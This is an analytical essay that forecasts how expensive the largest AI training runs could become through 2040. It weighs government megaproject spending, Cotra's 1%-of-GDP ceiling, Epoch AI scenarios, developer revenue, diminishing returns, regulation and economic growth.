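Governments have paid for projects of this size before. Epoch AI estimates that the Manhattan Project cost 0.4% of American GDP in its peak year, equivalent to about $122 billion in today's economy. NASA received 0.8% of GDP at the height of the Apollo programme, equivalent to about $244 billion.

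Cotra used larger percentages for the same projects, but hers are totals for several years, while Epoch AI's are for the most expensive single year. Hadshar quotes her as putting the Manhattan Project at about 1.7% of a year's GDP over five years and Apollo at about 3.6% over its four peak years. Spread evenly, these totals are about 0.34% a year for Manhattan and 0.9% for Apollo.

The Apollo figures are slightly inconsistent, because an average of 0.9% cannot be higher than a peak of 0.8%, but rounding or the use of a different year's GDP could explain the small gap. The Manhattan total is less certain. *Just how much are we spending on AI?* puts that project at $36 billion in 2025 dollars, or 0.9% of GDP in 1945. The $36 billion is close to the usual estimates for the whole project, so the total may have been nearer 0.9% than 1.7%.

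A $100 billion run would cost about 0.33% of today's US GDP, slightly less than the share spent on the Manhattan Project in its peak year. If the whole project cost five to ten times as much as the run, the total would be 1.6% to 3.3% of a year's GDP, roughly between Cotra's totals for Manhattan and Apollo. The United States could therefore pay for the run and the research over several years without spending a larger share of GDP than it did on Apollo.

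### What a national project could train

The idea has some official support. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China made a "Manhattan Project-like program" for artificial general intelligence its leading recommendation, and the Department of Energy has repeatedly compared AI to the Manhattan Project. In July 2025 Epoch AI estimated how large a training run such a project could complete by the end of 2027, though it did not predict or recommend one. It assumed the government would start the project, bring private companies' AI chips together and spend as large a share of GDP as the Manhattan Project or the Apollo program did at their peaks.

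Epoch AI's first calculation started from Apollo's share, $244 billion a year for three years. It assumed that 80% would go on hardware, that a dollar would buy 30% more computing power each year, and that the chips would do useful work at 40% of their maximum speed in 8-bit arithmetic. A run of 100 days would then use 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP. A second calculation, which instead extrapolated Nvidia's sales to American buyers, gave the equivalent of 27 million H100 chips and a run of about 3 × 10^29 FLOP. Epoch AI settled on 2 × 10^29, about 10,000 times the computation used for GPT-4, and thought the project would move the trend forward by about two years.

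That is larger than the 1.3 × 10^29 FLOP estimated earlier for a run with an amortised cost of $100 billion only because the assumptions differ. With the earlier estimate's 16-bit arithmetic and 30% utilisation, 27 million H100-equivalents would perform about 7 × 10^28 FLOP in 100 days. The project would have spent $732 billion over three years, but the run's amortised cost would be around $50 billion because most of the hardware's value would remain for later runs.

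Epoch AI's estimate that the chips would need 7.4 gigawatts of electricity is probably too low. At Colossus 2's ratio of computing to power, 27 million H100-equivalents would need about 23 gigawatts, and even at the better ratio expected for Meta's Hyperion, they would need 12 gigawatts. Epoch AI reduced the power in line with its 40% utilisation, although chips waiting for data still draw a good deal of electricity. The newly planned gas plants due in 2027 would supply 8.8 gigawatts, which is enough for Epoch AI's estimate but not for the higher ones. The plants would cost about $8 billion, and the government could speed up construction by using the Defense Production Act, which lets it put its own orders first.

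Epoch AI raised other doubts. A government might start such a project because of a war over Taiwan, which would cut off the supply of chips. Developers have to test each increase in scale before attempting the next, and extra money does little to speed up that work. A sudden government order could also drive up chip prices.

Private spending has since reduced the need for public money. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft plan about $730 billion of capital spending for 2026, which is about 2.4% of American GDP and three times NASA's share at the height of Apollo. Buyers around the world will have received roughly 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of the year, and the project would need a little over half of those. A government that wanted the largest possible run soon would gain more from combining existing chips than from buying new ones. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that consolidation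 alone would give the largest project four to five times as much computing power.

### Whether 1% of GDP is a sensible ceiling

Cotra's model caps long-run spending on one training run at 1% of the largest economy's GDP, a ceiling she based on the two megaprojects. That would be about $305 billion today, more than Amazon, the biggest spender, plans to invest in total this year.

The ceiling of 1% of GDP looks high once the cost of research is included. Cotra compared the cost of computation for one run with the cost of whole projects, but she also thought a whole project would cost 2 to 10 times as much as its final run. If a run cost 1% of a year's GDP, the whole project would then cost 2% to 10%. The low end is close to the Manhattan Project's total, and the high end is nearly three times Apollo's. For a leading developer, the whole project is more likely to cost five to ten times as much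 as the final run. At that ratio, the final run would cost 0.17% to 0.34% of GDP in a project the size of Manhattan, and 0.36% to 0.72% in one the size of Apollo.

The length of a single run also limits its cost. Hadshar quotes a tournament team that considered it unwise to run experiments for more than a few months, which restricts spending to the computing that can be done in parallel. A nine-month run costing $305 billion would need about 48 gigawatts, more than all the world's AI data centres have now. This is a strong objection to spending 1% of GDP on a run in the next few years, but it has little bearing on 2050.

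There are also reasons to think the 1% ceiling is too low. *Just how much are we spending on AI?* estimates that the United States spent 37.8% of its GDP on the Second World War in 1944, so the atomic bomb accounted for only about a hundredth of war spending. A government that believed its survival depended on one training run could pay far more than 1%. If AI caused explosive economic growth, as one tournament forecast allowed for, the ceiling would rise with GDP, and Cotra's assumption of 3% growth would be much too low.

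A government might also get more chips for its money. One online commentator suggested that it could force Nvidia to sell them near cost, which he thought would let each dollar buy 22 times as much. He based this on the price of a consumer graphics card with a similar-sized processor, and ignored most of the cost of the memory and packaging that an AI chip needs. The real saving would be much smaller, though Nvidia's profits leave room for some.

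A reader of Cotra's draft argued instead that a company might devote a larger share of its resources to transformative AI than a government would, because it does not have to pay for welfare or an army. But the largest company has far less to spend than the United States, and the reader guessed that the two effects would roughly cancel out.

A limit of 1% of GDP is reasonable, and perhaps low, for what a rich country would pay in an emergency. For a project with Apollo's political support, 0.2% to 0.7% is easier to defend. If GDP grows 3% a year from today's level, that range would be roughly $90 billion to $320 billion in 2040, so only a limit at the very bottom of it would rule out a $100 billion run.

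## 2027 to 2040: how long the growth could last

If the cost of the largest training run keeps growing 3.5-fold a year from Grok 4's $490 million, it will pass 1% of American GDP in late 2030 and all of it in 2034. Lennart Heim, who led research on computing at the Centre for the Governance of AI, similarly warned in 2023 that the hardware to train one new frontier model could in theory cost more than American GDP by around the mid-2030s, according to Fortune (2024). Growth this fast has to end within a few years. Whether Cotra's forecast holds depends on how much the largest run costs by then and how spending changes afterwards.

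### Four paths from the latest known run

The table shows four possible paths for spending, starting in mid-2025 with Grok 4, the most expensive run with a detailed public estimate. All sums are in constant dollars. American GDP starts at $30.5 trillion in 2026 and grows 3% a year, the rate Cotra assumed.

| Path | Passes $100 billion | Passes 1% of US GDP | Cost in mid-2040 | Share of GDP in mid-2040 |
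|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every two years throughout | late 2040 | 2045 | $89 billion | 0.2% |
| Grows 3.5-fold a year to $100 billion, then doubles every two years | late 2029 | 2033 | $4.2 trillion | 9% |
| Grows 3.5-fold a year to $100 billion, then 3% a year with GDP | late 2029 | never | $137 billion | 0.3% |
| Grows 3.5-fold a year until mid-2027, then stays flat | never | never | $6 billion | 0.01% |

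If the cost doubles every two years, it falls slightly short of $100 billion in mid-2040 because Grok 4 cost only about half of what Cotra assumed for 2025. At growth of 3.5 times a year, the largest run would cost $1.7 billion in mid-2026. If the cost then doubled every two years, it would pass $100 billion in early 2038 and reach $220 billion in mid-2040.

The three faster paths require a run of about $3 billion by the end of 2026, but the highest public estimates are around $500 million. The date when the cost reaches $100 billion also depends on which past growth rate continues. At 2.9 times a year, the rate from GPT-3 to Grok 4, it would be mid-2030. At the 2.4 times a year that Cottier and colleagues measured, it would be the summer of 2031.

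Spending on the largest training run could level off at $6 billion even if the data centre boom continues. A three-month run on a $100 billion cluster costs about $6 billion, so companies could build several such clusters without anyone spending more on a single run.

### Why fast growth now leaves less room later

Doubling every two years is much easier from $490 million than from $100 billion. If the largest run costs $100 billion in mid-2030, doubling every two years would raise the cost to $400 billion in 2034, when it would pass 1% of American GDP, and to $3.2 trillion in 2040, about 7% of GDP. The table's 2040 figure is higher because its fast path reaches $100 billion several months earlier.

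If the developer's whole R&D compute budget, including the run, were five times the cost of the run, it would total $16 trillion, about a third of GDP. At today's ratio of construction cost to amortised cost, the data centres for a nine-month run would cost $19 trillion. Better chips would provide more computing for the same money but would not reduce these sums, because the path fixes how much developers spend.

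In 2040, 1% of GDP will be about $460 billion, or 940 times the cost of Grok 4, which is slightly less than ten doublings. Spending that doubles every two years from Grok 4 would double seven and a half times by mid-2040. If it instead grew 3.5-fold a year, it would double almost eight times by late 2029, leaving only two doublings for the next eleven years. To stay within 1% of GDP, it would then have to slow to doubling about every five years.

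Faster economic growth would allow more spending, but GDP would have to grow about 18% a year from 2026 for a $3.2 trillion run to cost only 1% of it in 2040. Recent growth has been below even Cotra's 3%. American GDP grew an average of 2.4% a year from the end of 2019 to the end of 2024, and 2.2% over the following year, according to Bivens in *An Overview of the Macroeconomics of AI in the U.S.* If GDP grew 2.2% a year, the run would cost nearly 8% of it in 2040.

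Cotra's model would not follow such a path, because its doubling time lengthens as spending approaches the cap. If a $100 billion run came early, her forecast date for it would be about ten years too late. Spending would also be less likely to double every two years in the 2030s than if it had grown slowly from the start.

### Forecasts that go beyond 2030

Very few people have forecast the cost of a training run as far ahead as 2040. Cotra did, and the 2022 tournament included a question about 2050. Most later work stops in 2030. Epoch AI says that current trends "appear set to continue through 2030", and its study of physical limits ends then too.

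The most useful exception is Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), which gives three scenarios for the purchase price of the hardware used in the largest run, including servers and network equipment but not the building. In the median scenario, the price roughly triples every year until 2030, and then shortages of power and chips slow its growth. In the conservative scenario, disappointing progress stops developers from building anything larger than the clusters already under construction. In the aggressive scenario, investors expect widespread automation and trillions of dollars of revenue within a decade.

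Epoch AI gave growth rates for the years after 2030 but reported results only up to 2030. The table extends those rates to 2040 and converts the hardware prices into the amortised cost of a run, excluding energy.

| Scenario | Hardware in 2030 | Yearly growth after 2030 | Hardware in 2040 | Three-month run in 2040 | Nine-month run in 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | none | $30 billion | $2.4 billion | $6.6 billion |
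| Median | $200 billion | 20% | $1.2 trillion | $98 billion | $270 billion |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | 30% | $13.8 trillion | $1.1 trillion | $3.0 trillion |

In the median scenario, the largest run first costs $100 billion between about 2035 and 2040, depending on how long the run lasts. That is close to Cotra's forecast, but spending grows much faster than in hers until 2030 and more slowly afterwards. At 20% a year, spending doubles every 3.8 years. Even at the aggressive scenario's 30%, it doubles every 2.6 years, so none of the three scenarios has spending double every two years after 2030.

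Epoch AI first set the 2030 figures at $300 billion for the median scenario and $2 trillion for the aggressive one, but lowered them after adding up the electricity all the projected models would need. In the reduced median scenario, training still takes about 50 gigawatts, half the AI capacity Epoch AI expected worldwide by then. The aggressive scenario needs 700 gigawatts and $13 trillion of hardware, which Epoch AI called plausible but unlikely.

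In *Slowdown After 2028*, Vladimir Nesov (2025) expects spending to level off sooner unless AI becomes a transformative commercial success. He estimates that the cost of the largest training system grew 2.35-fold a year, from $4–5 billion in 2024 to $22–28 billion in 2026. On that trend, the largest system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. He considers the first figure borderline plausible and thinks companies could not pay the second without a breakthrough. A three-month run on the $140 billion system would cost about $8 billion, so in this forecast the largest run levels off only slightly above the plateau in the table of paths.

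Once spending plateaued, training compute would grow only as fast as chips improved. Nesov calculated that at 1.4 times a year, repeating the 2,000-fold increase he expected between 2022 and 2028 would take 22 years, until about 2050. One reader replied that competition could remove most of Nvidia's profit margin and cut the cost of a data centre by 30% to 60%. Nesov answered that even a 60% saving would shorten the wait by less than three years.

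Construction has so far outpaced both cautious forecasts. At $38 billion per gigawatt, Colossus 2 would cost about $47 billion to build, well above Nesov's range for 2026. About $30 billion of that would pay for servers and networking, so the hardware in Epoch AI's conservative scenario for 2030 may already exist. But SpaceX rents part of the site to other developers, and nobody outside the company knows whether it has ever used the whole site for one run.

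Simple extrapolations beyond 2030 mostly show when a trend becomes impossible. World Commerce Review's *The tension between AI and productivity* extends the growth rate from Cottier and colleagues to get $60 billion for one run in 2030 and nearly $6 trillion in 2035, and calls the second figure implausible. Martens (2024), in *The tension between exploding AI investment costs and slow productivity growth*, expected only that costs could reach billions of dollars by 2030, and warned of an "economic winter" if productivity did not grow enough to justify them.

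### Smaller gains for each extra dollar

Companies will stop increasing the size of their runs if a larger one no longer brings a large enough improvement. Toby Ord, a philosopher who has written a series of essays on AI scaling, told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that also publishes interviews, that halving a model's remaining error takes a million times as much computation. If that relationship holds at every scale, then

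remaining error ∝ (training compute)^(−0.05)

and ten times as much computation removes only about 11% of the error. An amortised $100 billion run, with about 260 times Grok 4's computation, would remove roughly a quarter of it.

Reinforcement learning may be even less efficient. Ord says in his one-line essay summaries in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* that it scales much worse than pre-training or giving a model more computation when it answers. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series*, a reader's response, sums up the result by saying that ten times as much reinforcement learning gives about the same gain as three times as much computation when the model answers. A model often has to complete a long chain of reasoning before it learns whether its answer was right, so it gets little information for the computation it uses.

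The usual reply is that a small reduction in error can make a model much more useful. A program that fails one time in ten needs constant supervision, while one that fails one time in a hundred may replace a worker. Ord's formula does not measure that difference in usefulness, and a customer who pays for the more reliable program does not care how much computation the improvement took.

Progress in AI capabilities has not slowed yet. Epoch AI combines many tests into one index, on which the best models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024. Models without the newer reasoning methods gained 6 points a year. The continued pace is consistent with Ord's prediction in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* of "appreciable slowing in 2027+ rather than 2026". He expected new computing capacity and the remaining gains from larger pre-training to sustain progress for a while.

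Companies' spending will depend on the value of the next improvement as well as on diminishing returns. As each reduction in error takes more computation, training runs become more expensive, and companies will keep paying for them only if the improvement is worth the price. Heim told Fortune that to spend 1% of GDP on one run, "the capabilities need to be quite good."

### Whether revenue can keep pace

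Investors can pay for a few years of growth before revenue arrives, but their money will eventually run out. Heninger's *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* (2025) found that total capital raised was growing 2.2-fold a year at OpenAI, 3.5-fold at Anthropic and 3.3-fold at xAI. If those rates continued, the three companies would have received about $780 billion by July 2027, more than 60% of the venture capital under management in the United States, and more than the world's total wealth by July 2033. Heninger uses this projection to test whether the trend can last, and concludes that most of the money would have to come from new wealth that AI created.

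Some evidence also suggests a gap between investment and income. According to a report quoted by Fortune (2025), the world was $800 billion short of what it needed to keep pace with demand for AI, even after counting the savings that AI would bring. Earlier estimates of the revenue that AI infrastructure needs also suggest a gap.

The best reply is that revenue growth at the two leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, has accelerated as they have become larger. Their combined annualised revenue tripled in 2024 and grew more than fourfold in 2025. Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026) reports that it then rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August.

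Anthropic's and OpenAI's own projections were much more cautious. Heninger reports that in 2025 Anthropic thought its revenue "could reach as high as" $34.5 billion in 2027. Its annualised revenue passed $47 billion in May 2026, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI projected that its revenue would grow about 1.5 times a year and reach $100 billion or $125 billion in 2029. One reader of Heninger's article estimated that, unless models improved significantly, a single company could earn only about $100 billion a year, from five million professionals paying $20,000 each. Neither company had clearly reached that limit by August, so the estimate remains untested.

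To do a $100 billion training run alongside the usual amount of research, a developer would need a total R&D compute budget of $500 billion to $1 trillion. If it spent half its revenue on R&D compute, it would need revenue of $1 trillion to $2 trillion a year, two to four times Alphabet's current revenue.

| Growth of combined revenue after August 2026 | Developer's revenue reaches $1 trillion | Developer's revenue reaches $2 trillion |
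|---|---|---|
| 2 times a year | late 2030 | late 2031 |
| 1.5 times a year | late 2033 | mid-2035 |

Both growth rates are much lower than the recent one, but either would still let a developer pay for a $100 billion run out of revenue well before 2040. That developer would, however, have to earn more than any company does today and keep spending half of its revenue on research. Revenue growth is therefore strong evidence that training costs can keep rising for several years, but much weaker evidence that they can keep rising through the 2030s. By the same calculation, a $3.2 trillion run would require revenue of $32 trillion to $64 trillion a year, which no company could earn in an economy growing at close to its present rate.

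### Experiments, customers and cheaper algorithms

Even a rich developer may prefer to spend on something other than a larger final training run. Computing that serves customers earns revenue immediately, while a training run earns nothing until it finishes. Axios reports that efficiency gains have sharply lowered the cost of computing, but usage has grown even faster, so total spending keeps rising. It also cites a Bloomberg report that demand for OpenAI's shares had weakened after the company spent heavily on compute, while Anthropic had shown more discipline.

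OpenAI's own plans also suggest slower growth in research spending. According to a reader of *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI*, projections for 2025 to 2030 that The Information published in 2025 showed OpenAI's spending on R&D compute rising by the largest amount in 2026 and levelling off by 2027 or 2028. If final training runs kept taking about a tenth of that spending, their cost would level off too. But the projections are more than a year old, and OpenAI's revenue has grown faster than the company expected.

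A developer could still make its final runs more expensive by giving them a larger share of its research budget. Raising that share from 10% to 40% would allow a fourfold increase without a larger budget. But a developer can do this only once or twice, and it would leave less computing for the experiments that make a large run worth attempting.

Better algorithms might make such a large run unnecessary. In its scenarios, Epoch AI cites published estimates of algorithmic progress ranging from 1.8 to 5.3 times a year. Over five years, those rates would cut the computation needed for a fixed level of performance by a factor of about 19 or about 4,200. A company that wanted only that level of performance could spend far less, and competitors could copy an expensive model cheaply before its developer had recovered the cost.

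Better algorithms have so far let the leading developers achieve more with each dollar, but have not reduced their total spending. GPT-5 is the main exception, and probably a temporary one. Epoch AI left algorithmic progress out of its investment scenarios because there was little evidence about how it affects spending. The effect probably depends on whether customers keep paying more for the best model. If they come to regard an older model as good enough, better algorithms will lower the cost of the largest run; otherwise, developers will use the savings to train a better model.

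### Pauses and regulation

A safety problem could stop a training run, and a law could forbid one above a certain size. Epoch AI excluded the effect of regulation from its scenarios, so it did not estimate how likely either is to change spending. A one-year pause would move the $100 billion run from late 2029 to late 2030 on the fast paths, or from late 2040 to late 2041 with two-year doubling. The delay might be shorter, because companies could keep building data centres during the pause and then start with a larger run.

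Current thresholds based on compute do not limit spending. The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of 10^25 FLOP to identify models that may pose "systemic risks" and places extra duties on their developers. A run with an amortised cost of $100 billion would use about 13,000 times that much compute, but the extra duties would cost very little compared with the run.

A legal limit on the size of training runs would have a much larger effect. If governments prohibited runs above 10^27 FLOP, the largest legal run would cost a little under $1 billion at today's prices. That cost would fall every year as chips improved, so a fixed limit would eventually reduce spending on the largest runs. The limit would have to cover every country able to build the data centres, or developers could move the work elsewhere.

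### Competition and the supply of computing

Competition encourages developers to spend more than they would without rivals. A company that skips one generation of models may lose its customers and the revenue to pay for the next generation. But competition also divides the available chips and electricity. In Epoch AI's median scenario, all the models trained in a year together use about five times as much computation as the largest run. In its aggressive scenario, more than 50 models use at least a tenth as much computation as the largest.

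The supply of AI computing is becoming more concentrated. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI computing at the end of 2025. If their combined share is 20% and their computing grows fourfold a year while the world's triples, their share will double in about two and a half years and reach roughly 80% within five. Until then, they can grow faster than the industry by taking capacity from other users. Chinese competitors are unlikely to outbid them soon, since Epoch AI found that China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

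Once the leading developers use most of the world's AI computing, their computing can grow only as fast as the total supply. Epoch AI calculates that to keep up fourfold growth, companies would then have to more than double their capital spending every year, even after allowing for better chips. AI capital spending is already approaching $1 trillion a year, about 3% of American GDP. If it were $1 trillion in 2027 and doubled every year, it would reach $8 trillion in 2030, or 23% of American GDP. Epoch AI concludes that the growth of computing is "not sustainable unless the world fundamentally changes soon."

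Computing would keep growing even if spending grew more slowly. If capital spending stayed constant, companies would still, for several years, add new chips faster than old ones wore out, and each generation of chips would do more work. This makes a sudden end to larger training runs unlikely, but it supports only a few more years of growth.

Government money could replace some private investment if investors lost confidence. Most of the range suggested earlier for a government run in 2040, $90 billion to $320 billion, would be enough for spending to keep growing with GDP after reaching $100 billion, but not enough for five more doublings. A government might spend more in an emergency, but it would have little reason to do so every year once the emergency had passed.

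### Whether AI could make the economy grow faster

Only much faster economic growth could make a multi-trillion-dollar run affordable. If AI systems could do most of the work people do, companies could add workers by building data centres, and the economy might grow many times faster than it does now. Part of the extra output could pay for larger runs, which could produce more capable AI workers.

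An economic model called GATE takes this reasoning to an extreme. Epoch AI reports that investing $25 trillion in AI, most of a year's American GDP, would already be optimal in the model, but calls the result dubious. Real investors do not know how large the returns will be, and a mistake on that scale would be ruinous. Epoch AI expects them to increase their investment about tenfold at a time, checking the returns from each increase before making the next. When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, sought $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chip manufacturers did not believe it was possible.

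Each wait lasts longer as projects get larger. Epoch AI acknowledges that better tests of economic usefulness could let investors judge a model sooner, and that robots could speed up construction. But those improvements would matter most after AI had begun to automate a large part of the economy, so they can do little to help fund the first steps.

Conventional forecasts of AI's economic effect are far smaller than such a path would need. Economists at Goldman Sachs, quoted by Fortune, expected AI to raise GDP by about 0.4% over the next few years and by 1.5% in total as more people adopted it. At today's GDP, 1.5% is worth about $460 billion a year, less than half of current AI capital spending, and AI developers would receive only part of it. Growth had not accelerated by the end of 2025 either. Bivens reports that American growth slowed to an annual rate of 1.4% in the last quarter, partly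 because of government cuts and a shutdown.

Slow growth in 2025 is weak evidence about growth in 2035, since the most capable systems are recent and companies take years to reorganise around a new technology. But AI would have to raise American growth from about 2% a year to 18%, and keep it there from now on, for the cost of the largest run to double every two years throughout the 2030s from $100 billion and still equal only 1% of GDP in 2040.
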